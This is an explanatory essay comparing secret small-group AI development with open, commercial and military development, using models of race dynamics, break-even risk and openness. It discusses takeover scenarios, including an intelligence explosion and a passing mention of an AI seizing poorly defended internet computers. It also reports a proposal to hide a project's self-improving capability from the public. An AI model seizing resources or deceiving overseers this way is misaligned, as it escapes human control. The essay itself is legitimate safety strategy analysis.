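# Secret AI Research by Small Groups or Open Scientific and Military Development: Which Is Safer?

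## What is being compared, and how the question arose

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have long disagreed about whether AI should be developed in secret or in the open. Some have argued that a small, careful group working in secret would build advanced AI more safely than universities, companies and armed forces would. Others reply that secrecy hides mistakes, provokes rivals and leaves a few people with too much power.

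The dispute is mostly about two levels of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is at least as good as skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that is far better at it than the best humans. A mistake with either could be very hard to undo, so people who would happily publish an ordinary program hesitate to publish one of these.

"Safer" can mean two things in this debate. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) separates a control problem from a political problem. The control problem, which most researchers now discuss under the name alignment, is how to design AI systems that do what their developers intend, including in situations the developers did not test. The political problem is how to get the people and institutions that such systems empower to use them for the common good. A way of organising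 research can do well on one problem and badly on the other. A secret team might solve alignment and then impose its wishes on everyone else. Open development might spread power more widely but allow the least careful group to build a powerful system first.

### Four arrangements, two properties

People in this debate imagine a small secret project as a group of roughly ten to a few hundred people that hides its methods, results and progress from outsiders. Because outsiders would know little about such a project, the examples people argue over are mostly proposals.

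In open development, researchers promptly publish their methods and results, and sometimes their code and models. University science mostly works this way. Military development is state-funded research for defence. It is usually large and classified, so only people with security clearances can review it. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

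The comparison also includes the commercial laboratory, a company that builds the strongest models, sells access to them and keeps most of its methods private. Early versions of the debate mostly left it out. It now needs separate treatment because a small number of firms and elite institutions hold most of the access to the strongest models and the computing power behind them, as *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes.

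| Arrangement | Typical size | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Small secret project | Ten to a few hundred people | Nothing by design, perhaps not even that the project exists |
| Open development | Anything from one student to a worldwide field | Methods and results, sometimes code and models |
| Military development | Often thousands, counting contractors | Broad aims and budgets at most |
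| Commercial laboratory | Hundreds to thousands | The product, plus whatever the company chooses to publish |

The size of a research project doesn't determine how secret it is, though people often argue as if it did. A three-person university group can publish everything it does, and a weapons programme can keep the work of a whole town secret.

Many arguments for a small secret project support only its small size or only its secrecy. Carl Shulman, who worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, once said that a main purpose of a small team was to have people who could stop and abandon a design they could not show to be safe. Commenters on Wei Dai's online post *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) brought the passage up again. Shulman's argument is about size, and would apply equally to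 a small team that published every week. The worry that a careless rival will copy a dangerous result is a reason for secrecy, but a secret programme of ten thousand people would address it as well as one of fifty, or better if the smaller programme had worse security.

The two properties interact, because general secrecy reduces small groups' chances of finishing first. Bostrom suggested that if development is perfectly closed, so that every developer has to make all the discoveries and build all the components in-house, a group's odds of finishing first grow more than proportionally with its size, unless the winning design turns out to be extremely simple. A group a tenth as big as its rival then has less than a tenth of the rival's chance. If everyone instead works from a shared stock of published ideas, and the winner is whoever adds the last missing insight, the odds grow roughly in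 proportion to size.

Researchers in the secret project people imagine avoid this problem by reading everyone else's papers without publishing their own, which works only as long as everyone else keeps publishing.

### Openness has several parts

Secrecy comes in parts as well as degrees. Bostrom called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions", and pointed out that even the most open laboratory of 2017 could have gone further, for instance by putting always-on webcams and microphones in its offices so that outsiders could listen to research conversations and management meetings. His dimensions, with a gloss on what each gives an outsider, are roughly these:

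- Source code, which lets an outsider replicate a piece of work and build on it.
- Science, meaning algorithms and insights. A competent rival who has the idea can write the code.
- Data, the material from which a system learns.
- Capabilities, or what the system can do. Even the bare news that something works tells rivals where to look.
- Safety techniques, which other developers can adopt or criticise.
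- Goals, or what the organisation means to do with the system once it has it.

Much of the current argument is about open-weight models, which have no separate entry in that list. Model weights are the numbers a system learns in training, and whoever has them and enough computing power can run the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but that does not necessarily make it open source. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) explains that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, also requires sufficiently detailed information about the training data. There are many steps between full secrecy and full release. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) reproduces a gradient that runs from access through an API, where customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines, to the release of both weights and data.

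The parts of openness should be considered separately because they have different effects. Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good on almost any view, but that openness about code, science and perhaps capabilities might make the race between developers closer. Whether AI research should be open therefore has no single answer, even for one laboratory at a given time.

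Releasing something also does not guarantee that anyone can use it. *When Openness Fails* (2025) takes up a distinction between the properties of a release (such as its licence and included components), the actions it allows others to take, and the effects people hope for, such as transparency. A release can have one of these without the next. An outside researcher may have a model's weights and a licence to modify them but lack the computers to do it. Publication alone therefore does not show that anyone has checked the work.

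### The case for a local effort

The idea that one team might determine the outcome for everyone rests on a conjecture by the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he suggested that a clever enough machine could improve its own design, and that each improvement would help it find the next, until people could no longer keep up. He called this the "intelligence explosion", as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. If it happens quickly, whoever starts it may end up with no competitors.

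Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found MIRI, recalls in an essay on the site Read the Sequences that a future funder asked him in 1998 whether a reasonable-sized team could build the self-improving AI he had described. He answered that "it would take a Manhattan Project and thirty years". A year or two later he decided that a small organisation could at least do some preliminary development work, and that decision led to MIRI.

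In the book chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted ways of reducing a risk by how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a particular task. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large group, such as a legislature or the countries of the world, to act in a certain way. A unanimous strategy needs everyone to do so, so a single defector ruins it. He considered unanimous strategies unworkable and thought majoritarian ones would take decades. He thought local strategies were usually the most plausible, because a hundred million dollars is hard to raise but far easier to get than a global political change.

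Which kind of strategy suits AI depends, on his account, on facts about the technology that nobody gets to choose.

If no single AI can do catastrophic damage, and a majority of well-behaved systems can keep the rest in check, it is enough for most developers to get things right. They can learn from one another's successes, and a law could require them to report their safety strategies publicly. If instead the first AI to cross some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself, determines what happens afterwards, then "We only need to get Friendly AI right in one place and one time", as Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote. Friendly AI is his name for AI that is reliably good for people. But someone must get it right on the first try, before anybody else builds AI to a lower standard. If any one bad system can destroy everyone, however many good ones exist, every developer would have to get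 it right. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing from a deck of cards until the ace of clubs turns up.

Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in machine intelligence were likely, though he admitted he had no precise calculation to offer. He argued for planning around them because a plan made for slowly growing AI fails catastrophically if there is a jump, whereas a team that has prepared for a jump can switch to helping the majority if none comes.

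This is a reasonable argument for a local effort, but it doesn't assume secrecy, since a local team could work openly. Secrecy arguably weakens the asymmetry too, because a team that has hidden its work for years has given the majority little to learn from and little reason to trust it when it finally offers help. The case for secrecy needs a further premise, either that outsiders would copy the work without the safety measures, or that they would interfere.

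*Self-improving AGI* (2011), a post on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, discusses the risk that outsiders would interfere with AI development. Its writer, a German with a background in psychology, expected the public to be indifferent to superintelligence only while it sounded like science fiction. Once robots became common, people would take the idea seriously and be terrified, and states left out of the work might turn violent. The writer therefore favoured a "semi-covert international effort" modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. Its members would describe their system as roughly human-level and keep quiet about its capacity to improve itself.

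That proposal differs from secret research by a small group because the effort would be large and its existence public. It would hide its capabilities and aims by telling people something false, which goes further than declining to publish. The writer also conceded that the preference was gut-level.

The post was poorly received. When its writer edited it on 8 July 2011, it had just over zero points, and the writer complained that nobody had offered a proper rebuttal. Commenters had objected that under secrecy fewer people would look at the code, that separate teams would not pass on warnings, and that a project caught lying would lose all trust, though one of them was more afraid of incompetent people getting public copies. Another argued that secrecy helps a project that is fully funded and already right about everything, because it keeps outsiders from interfering, but hurts any other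 project. That seems to capture the main disagreement, but a team cannot easily tell which kind of project it is.

In October 2013 Yudkowsky described MIRI's mission to a few sceptical outsiders as "just go do it", because civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem. He added that the work need not happen in MIRI's own basement. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Holden Karnofsky asks whether MIRI should be thinking mainly about building its own Friendly AI or about producing public goods, which is roughly the choice between a secret project and an open one. Another of the sceptics was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

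MIRI later made its research confidential by default for about four or five years, according to a commenter under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* who had spent a lot of time with its researchers. The commenter doubted that MIRI's central plan had ever been to build an AI itself, but others in the thread disagreed, citing documents from as early as 2001. MIRI has since shifted away from alignment papers, and *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* lists technical governance work and a book as the institute's recent output.

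### From open publication to closed laboratories

When these arguments began, the alternative to a secret project was a field that published most of what it found. In 2017 Bostrom wrote that most leading developers were highly, though not maximally, open. OpenAI, then new, was named for openness. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. It was in the companies' interest to allow this, because talented researchers preferred employers who let them publish and build a reputation.

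That changed within a few years. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that, starting with GPT-3, a language model announced in 2020, OpenAI and much of the industry kept their weights closed and their training procedures secret. OpenAI also reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement before releasing GPT-4.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data and risk mitigation. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Companies that prepare their own transparency reports and engage with the graders score considerably higher, so the index partly measures the effort they put into reporting. But the drop in 2025 is large, and it fits with a second source. The Social Science Research Council, summarising Stanford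 University's AI Index for 2026, reports that the most capable models are now among the least transparent.

Some AI development has become more open. Meta released its Llama models with downloadable weights, and the French company Mistral and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek followed. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, the number of open-weight models has grown faster than the number of closed ones since 2023, and the gap in performance has shrunk. Published research also seems, if anything, to have become more open. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five leading conferences, where 94% of the papers in 2024 were empirical. Outsiders can verify such papers only with good documentation and access to things like code and data.

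Even so, downloadable weights often come with little explanation of how they were made. In the data from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, models with disclosed training data made up over 79% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% by 2025. *What Carries Forward* (2026) scores 41 model entries on what their developers disclosed about pretraining, the long first stage of training, and the mean was 8.90 out of 24. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same model family, disclosure fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed level seven times. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3. The entries are a selection, so the averages may not hold for the whole industry.

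The next step may be internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own model before, or without, releasing it publicly. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected laboratories to keep models that can do AI research internal, while 20% expected public release. The sample is small, and some interviewees said that the need to earn money, leaks by insiders, and a culture of boasting could work against keeping models internal.

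This changes the comparison, because in 2026 large, partly closed companies ordinarily build the strongest AI, and they already have much of the secrecy that people once proposed for a small group. A small secret project starting today would also find less published about how the strongest systems work, though it could download a capable model to start from.

In the discussion under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, one reply to Dai granted that MIRI's supposed plan was very bad but said that this alone could not count against it, because its defenders had claimed only that the other plans were worse. On that view, each consideration has to be compared across all four arrangements. The considerations include whether a small hidden group could finish first and how its secrecy would affect how careful its rivals are. Publication may give dangerous knowledge to the wrong people,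 but it may also be how someone finds the fatal mistake in time. A hidden project has to survive leaks, theft and possibly attack. If it succeeds, a few people will control the strongest AI in the world, and everyone else will have to rely on their good intentions.

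## Whether a small secret group could build advanced AI first

A careful group can make advanced AI safer by building it, but only if the group finishes first. If another team wins, that team's system matters instead, and the careful group's methods probably go unused, especially if the group kept them secret. The expected safety benefit of a small secret project is therefore its safety advantage multiplied by its chance of winning.

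### The break-even condition

Four quantities are enough to work out when such a project helps:

- r is the chance of catastrophe if the group never enters the race and somebody else builds the first superintelligence.
- r_s is the chance of catastrophe if the secret group builds it.
- w is the chance that the secret group wins.
- d is how much the group's entry raises the risk from everybody else, for instance because rivals who suspect a hidden competitor start to hurry.

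If the group stays out, the risk is r. If it enters, it wins with probability w, and the risk is then r_s. Otherwise somebody else wins, and the risk is r + d. The overall risk with the group in the race is therefore

w × r_s + (1 − w)(r + d)

and this is lower than r only if

w(r − r_s) > (1 − w)d.

The left side is the benefit of a safer winner, weighted by how likely that is, and the right side is the harm the group does by entering, weighted by how likely it is to lose.

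To illustrate the condition, suppose the others would fail with probability 0.20 and the secret group with probability 0.05, and that the group has a 2% chance of winning. Nobody has measured these numbers. The benefit is 0.02 × 0.15, or 0.003. Dividing by 0.98, the probability that the others win, gives about 0.0031. So if the group's existence raises everyone else's risk from 20% to a little over 20.3%, the increase cancels the benefit, even though the group is four times safer than its rivals.

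Making the group safer barely raises the break-even point. Even a group that could not fail would break even at a rise of only 0.41 percentage points. Tripling the group's chance of winning, to 6%, would raise the break-even point to almost one percentage point.

Some people who see merit in closed projects think their safety advantage is much smaller than fourfold. One commenter on LessWrong rejected the idea that a closed project is the only hope, and granted such projects only a modest safety advantage. If "modest" means a 15% chance of failure, compared with 20% for other projects, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the other projects' risk is enough to cancel the benefit.

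Someone who holds the "only hope" view thinks r is close to 1. If everyone else is certain to fail, the group's entry can't raise their risk, so d is zero and any chance of winning is worth taking. This probably explains why people who are very pessimistic about other developers find small secret projects attractive, while people who think the others have a decent chance find such projects reckless.

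The group can also do harm without starting a race. If it hires researchers who would otherwise have published safety work, everyone else loses that work, and d should include that loss. But d could be negative if the group hires people away from a careless rival, in which case the group's entry helps even if the group never builds advanced AI.

The group's chance of winning, w, and its chance of failure, r_s, also depend on each other. Safety checks take time, and a group that insists on too much rigour will lose to one that doesn't. Suppose a group could choose between a 4% chance of winning with a 10% chance of failure and a 2% chance of winning with a 5% chance of failure. With r at 0.20, the expected benefit is 0.004 in the first case and 0.003 in the second, so the more careful option does less good.

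Winning also requires more than finishing first. If a careless team can build its own superintelligence a year later, the secret group has to use its lead to prevent that or persuade the other team to adopt its methods. So w is smaller than the chance of being first.

Roughly, w depends on:

- how many separate discoveries the group still needs, and how many it can read about
- how much computing power it needs and can pay for
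- whether it can hire good people with no product and few publications to show them
- how many other groups are trying
- how much time it spends on safety

People who disagree about small secret projects mostly disagree about the first two.

### One breakthrough or thousands of small improvements

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagree about whether a single project could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else.

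Hanson starts with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the main improvements to itself and repeatedly use the tools to improve one another until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

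The closest real case Hanson knows is Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would speed up their own improvement. His team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and email. The team was well ahead of its time and was using its own tools to build better ones. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubts it would have made much difference if Engelbart could have seen a demonstration of modern software. He says most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

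Yudkowsky thinks two factors explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. One is recursivity, his term for how directly a project's output feeds back into the project. The other is the way past gains make further gains easier. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but did not change their brains, whereas an AI that improves its own design also improves the designer.

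Neither example is strong evidence either way. Engelbart led only one team, and it might have failed for ordinary reasons such as losing its funding. Human evolution was unlike a research project, whose competitors can read its papers. Hanson grants that small teams have sometimes suddenly gained disproportionate power, but he can't recall a case where the power came from tools that rapidly improved one another.

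Hanson lists factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, and this list is the more useful part of the exchange for judging a secret group. The gap grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, which he calls lumpy design, and if competitors have very different resources. It shrinks if they can learn about each other's work, share standards, or need inputs from each other. He thinks the pioneers of farming and industry gained smaller advantages than those of earlier transitions, mainly because information leaked much more easily by then.

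A small secret group would need an unusual combination of conditions to build advanced AI first. A few good design choices would have to matter enough to make up for having fewer people, resources would have to matter little, and information would have to leak into the group but not out of it.

If Yudkowsky is right, a local breakthrough may let one project leave all the others behind, but that project could be the largest laboratory in the world rather than a small group.

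Ben Goertzel (2016), in *Transparent AGI*, ties the choice between open and closed development to the same question about design, a link he credits to his colleague Bill Hibbard. Goertzel is not neutral, since he helps lead OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. He says that if AGI depends on a fairly simple design, and anyone who "knows the trick" gets far better results than anything before, there is a reasonable argument for keeping the trick secret, provided one trusts the people who hold it. He sees much less reason for secrecy if the first powerful AGI is a complicated system with many different components.

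Goertzel argues that a complicated system takes years of incremental work, and in that time employees change jobs and take what they know with them. A large community can also look after the parts that no company cares much about, because some academic or hobbyist will find them interesting. He adds that a small, careful group can do things its own way without starting closed, by taking the public code and building its own version.

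Events since then have partly supported this argument. The strongest language models came from long incremental work by large teams, as Goertzel expected. But he used OpenAI as an example of a well-funded open-source effort, and it has since closed most of its methods. He also compared AGI to Linux, which volunteers and companies build together, but volunteers who can write code in their spare time can't supply a data centre. The complexity he pointed to does seem to count against small secret groups, though so far it has benefited large companies more than the open community.

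### How the odds change with size

Bostrom's claim that a group's odds grow faster than its size when nobody shares comes with a small model, which he describes as too simple to be realistic. Suppose building advanced AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher comes up with any particular idea at a steady rate of a per year. A lone researcher who works for y years has found a given idea with probability

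p = 1 − e^(−ay)

and has found all of them with probability p^k. A group of n researchers who share everything among themselves finds ideas n times as fast. Its chance of having a given idea is

q = 1 − e^(−any)

and its chance of having them all is q^k. The large group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely as the lone researcher to have succeeded by then. Since q is bigger than p, this ratio gets larger with every extra idea the work requires.

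Early on, when neither group is likely to have had a particular idea, a group ten times as large is about ten times as likely to have had it. The larger group is about a hundred times as likely to have had two particular ideas, and about a thousand times as likely to have had three.

Under the same assumptions, the table shows the odds in a race between two groups, one a tenth the size of the other, that work in complete isolation until one of them has every idea it needs. The last column applies the break-even condition to these odds, using the earlier risks of 20% and 5%.

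| Key ideas needed | Chance that the smaller group finishes first | Rise in the rival's risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.5 percentage points |
| 2 | 2.6% | 0.40 percentage points |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.14 percentage points |
| 5 | 0.15% | 0.02 percentage points |

If building advanced AI takes one idea, the smaller group has a one in eleven chance of doing it first, equal to its share of all the researchers. Bostrom expects roughly this under open development. If it takes five ideas and the groups don't share them, the smaller group's chance is about one in 670.

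A secret group that can read its rival's papers is more likely to finish first than in either of these cases. Suppose there are two ideas to find and the larger group publishes each one as soon as it finds it. The smaller group then finishes first about 13% of the time, because it can combine what it reads with an idea it has kept to itself. If the larger group stops publishing too, the figure drops back to 2.6%. So commercial laboratories have probably hurt small secret groups' chances by becoming more secretive.

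The model assumes that a hundred people can split up the work with no time lost in meetings, which favors large groups, but it also leaves out computing power, which favors small ones. A tenth of the competition is also a lot of people for a small group. A team of thirty would be that large only if the rest of the field had no more than three hundred people.

Computing power matters more as ideas spread. Bostrom points out that if everyone has the same algorithms, projects differ mainly in their computers and data, which favours whoever is already rich. He thought a small group was more likely to make a critical discovery about algorithms than to gain a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's computing power. The best situation for a small group is therefore what he calls a hardware overhang, in which there is already plenty of computing power and only one last invention is missing.

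### A new kind of AI from a small team

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn roughly as the human brain does, argued in 2025 that a small team may well be able to build a superintelligence quickly and with little computing power. This is the old idea of a "brain in a box in a basement".

Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from some approach other than large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. His main evidence is the human brain. People invented science and industry with brains that run on very little power and learn from far less text than a language model reads. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet. He thinks that once a system of the new kind does anything impressive at all, reaching superintelligence might take between zero and thirty person-years of further research, where thirty is equivalent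 to ten people working for three years.

If this is right, a small team's chances are far better than the table shows for several ideas and no sharing, because few ideas are missing and computing costs are low. Other developers also wouldn't speed up to compete, since the work would look irrelevant until shortly before it succeeded.

Safety depends on the chance that one particular careful team wins. If ten people can build advanced AI, many groups of ten can try. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some small team gets there first, and that a hundred such teams are about equally good. Each then has a 0.5% chance, and a rise of less than 0.1 percentage points in the other teams' risk would be enough to cancel the safety benefit of the careful team taking part. Byrnes doesn't recommend joining in. He thinks that people who try to invent the next kind of AI are making the problem worse, and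 he wants researchers to work on alignment before it arrives. At least one reader wondered whether his scenario would instead persuade well-meaning people to try to get there before another small group does.

There are several objections to the scenario itself:

- Finding the right algorithm may not be cheap. Researchers have to train and test each candidate, and testing can take a lot of computing power from the start.
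- The brain is cheap to run, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find the design. The cost of running a brain says little about the cost of discovering one.
- A system that did the work of the whole world's researchers would have to run many copies of itself, so it would need large resources at some point, even if it reached human level without them.
- Large companies also employ people who look for new approaches, and they have the computers ready. If there is a sudden jump to be had, they are well placed to make it, or to copy it.

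Byrnes answers the third by suggesting that the expensive stage might begin only after the team has a human-level system, which could then help pay for itself. He would presumably answer the fourth by saying that thirty person-years leaves little time for copying. The first two seem harder to answer. Language models have also kept improving quickly since he wrote, which makes it more likely that they will lead to advanced AI before any alternative does. Still, a small group has some chance of getting there first, since brains run on modest hardware.

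### What the work costs

If the first superintelligence looks more like today's systems, a small group would struggle to pay for it. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that continued, the largest training runs would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. Most of the money goes on chips and staff.

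Some models cost much less to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about 5.6 million dollars in computing time. That figure excludes the earlier research and trial runs, which a group starting from nothing would also have to pay for. DeepSeek could also study what others had already shown to work. Because it costs less to follow other developers than to lead them, falling costs may let a small group stay a year or so behind the leading developers without giving it much chance of catching up.

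A secret group has particular trouble raising money, because investors like to see customers and revenue, and a project with a hidden product has neither. The group might earn money by selling a weaker model, or by using its AI in a business such as financial trading, where firms already keep their methods secret. It might also find a billionaire willing to wait for a return. Even with funding, it may lose researchers who want to publish, and it would need large data centres, which are hard to hide.

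In his exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky mentions that an AI might get around the problem by taking over the poorly defended computers on the Internet and then defending them against other AIs. This wouldn't help a careful group, because the group would have to release its system before it had good reason to trust it.

### AI that does the research

AI developers already use their own models to write code and run experiments, so projects need fewer people than they used to. If AI systems can replace most research staff, a handful of scientists might direct thousands of AI workers and do the work of a very large group. In Bostrom's model, n would then include copies of an AI as well as people, and the number of copies depends on computing power.

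AI systems that can do research help small groups that have a lot of computers. An independent group could rent these systems from a company or download an open-weight model, but companies may keep their best systems for internal use. They would then have better AI researchers than the small group, as well as more of them.

Estimates of what an intelligence explosion would cost are very rough. One extrapolation from 2025 put the plausible range at $70 million to $2 trillion, with a middle range of $10 billion to $100 billion. Many small groups could afford the low end, but hardly anyone except governments and the largest companies could afford the middle range.

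All this suggests that a small secret group is more likely to be a few dozen researchers inside a large AI company than the kind of group people originally imagined. They could use the company's computers and its best unreleased models while telling the public, and perhaps most of their colleagues, very little. AI workers would make the secret easier to keep, because the company can monitor everything they do and erase their memories. Selling weaker models to the public could help pay for the work.

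A company's secret inner team would have a much better chance of finishing first than an independent team of the same size. But the original argument was about people chosen for their caution, who would stop if they couldn't show that a design was safe. A company will choose its inner team for other reasons too, so the higher w may come with a higher r_s.

AI workers may also speed up research less than this suggests. If progress depends mostly on large experiments, a thousand extra AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for computers. Ideas would then be plentiful and computing power would matter even more, which again puts an independent group at a disadvantage.

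### Two closed groups

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has tried something close to secret research by a small team. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most results from its new research directions internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. It worried that some results might help people build more powerful AI without making it safer. It also believed its researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to justify everything to outsiders along the way.

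By the end of 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, judged that this line of work had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. A critic of the policy thought it arrogant for a small group working alone to expect to build aligned AGI before the rest of the field, which was in effect collaborating, built AGI of any kind.

It's hard to say how much of the failure was due to secrecy. Outsiders can't see most of what MIRI tried, and researchers who published everything haven't solved alignment either. MIRI also had a small budget compared with any large AI company. Carl Shulman had hoped that a small team would be able to abandon a design that wasn't working, and MIRI did give up its main research programme and say so. That counts somewhat in favour of small groups, but it is evidence about r_s, and the case is discouraging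 for w.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) has far more money. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said the company's first product would be a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure wouldn't distract it from building one. SSI announced its existence and aim, and hid only its methods and results. Sutskever had favoured this kind of secrecy since at least 2016, when he wrote in an email to OpenAI's other leaders that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, because someone unscrupulous with overwhelming hardware could use published work to build an unsafe system.

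SSI raised a billion dollars in September 2024 and about two billion more in 2025, at a valuation of 32 billion dollars, when it had a few dozen employees at most. Gross left in the middle of 2025 and Sutskever took over as chief executive. The company had released no model by the end of that year. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever argued that making existing systems bigger would no longer be enough and the field needed new ideas. He said SSI's money went further than it seemed, because larger companies use much of their computing power to serve customers. He had also become more doubtful about working in private until the work was finished, and saw some value in letting people get used to powerful AI gradually.

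SSI's funding shows that a small closed group can raise billions of dollars with no product, at least if its founder is as well known as Sutskever. Very few people are, and three billion dollars is much less than the largest AI companies spend. SSI is also betting on a missing idea, and a small group has its best odds in that situation in both Bostrom's model and Byrnes's scenario. Outsiders can't easily tell whether SSI has found such an idea, so its rivals have to guess how close it is when they decide how much time they can give to safety.

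## How secrecy and the number of rivals change the care each takes

Rivals who have to guess how far along a secret project is may take more care or less. In the break-even condition, this effect is part of d, the rise in everybody else's risk when the group joins the race. If the group is unlikely to win, even a small d can cancel the benefit of its joining. Nobody has measured d, but several formal models suggest when it would be large, small or negative.

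### Buying speed with risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each of n teams has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works as intended with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

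Two more quantities determine how tempting it is to cut corners:

- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0 it doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- The range of capability, µ, is how much skill can vary. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, so skill usually decides the race when µ is 10, and recklessness matters more when µ is below 1.

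The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case it has added risk for nothing, at a cost of ε/n. The two effects balance when s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore

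1 − µ/(en)

or zero if µ is at least en.

If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses s = x/T, up to a maximum of 1, where T stands for en − e + 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful, and the strongest team still wins. Disasters happen mostly when the winner is weak, which requires all the others to be even weaker. The risk is

1 − nµ/((n + 1)T)

if µ is less than T, and T^n/((n + 1)µ^n) otherwise.

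If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. With full enmity, the leader can spend exactly its lead on safety and no more. The risk is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1))

if µ is less than e. If µ is larger, one has to add (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n), because some leaders are far enough ahead to be completely safe and have lead to spare.

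The table gives the risk of disaster in three cases.

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| n = 5, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| n = 2, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

In the first case, µ/(en) is exactly 1, so teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' take every precaution. The risk rises with each piece of information they gain. When each team learns its own capability, T is 2 and the risk is 1 − 4/6, or 0.33. When they also learn each other's, the risk is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 0.42.

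With five teams, even teams that don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, choose a safety level of only 0.4. The risk is 0.60, and it rises to 0.67 when they learn their own capabilities. Also learning their rivals' capabilities barely changes it. Here, going from two teams to five raises the risk much more than any change in what the teams know.

The third case halves both the enmity and the range of capability, and public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge, with a risk of 0.42 instead of 0.56. A team that knows only its own capability never takes full precautions, since T is 1.5 and even the best possible team chooses a safety level of 2/3. When capabilities are public, a leader at least half a point ahead can be completely safe, and this happens a quarter of the time. Armstrong and colleagues explain later in the paper that the effect of teams knowing more about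 each other depends on the enmity between them and on how much skill matters, although the abstract says only that it increases the danger.

### What a secret project changes

In the safest column of the table, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Secrecy can't produce that condition, because a secret project still knows what its own people and computers can do, and each rival knows the same about itself. At best, hiding results moves the race from the third column to the second.

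In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to universal ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. But that ignorance came from the difficulty of the problem, and hiding a project's results doesn't keep its own members ignorant.

Secrecy helps most when skill matters much more than recklessness. With two teams, full enmity and µ at 10, the risk is about 0.10 if capabilities are public and 0.01 if they are private. A strong team that can't see a close rival has no particular reason to cut corners, and it is unlikely that both teams are weak. This is probably the best argument for secrecy from the model.

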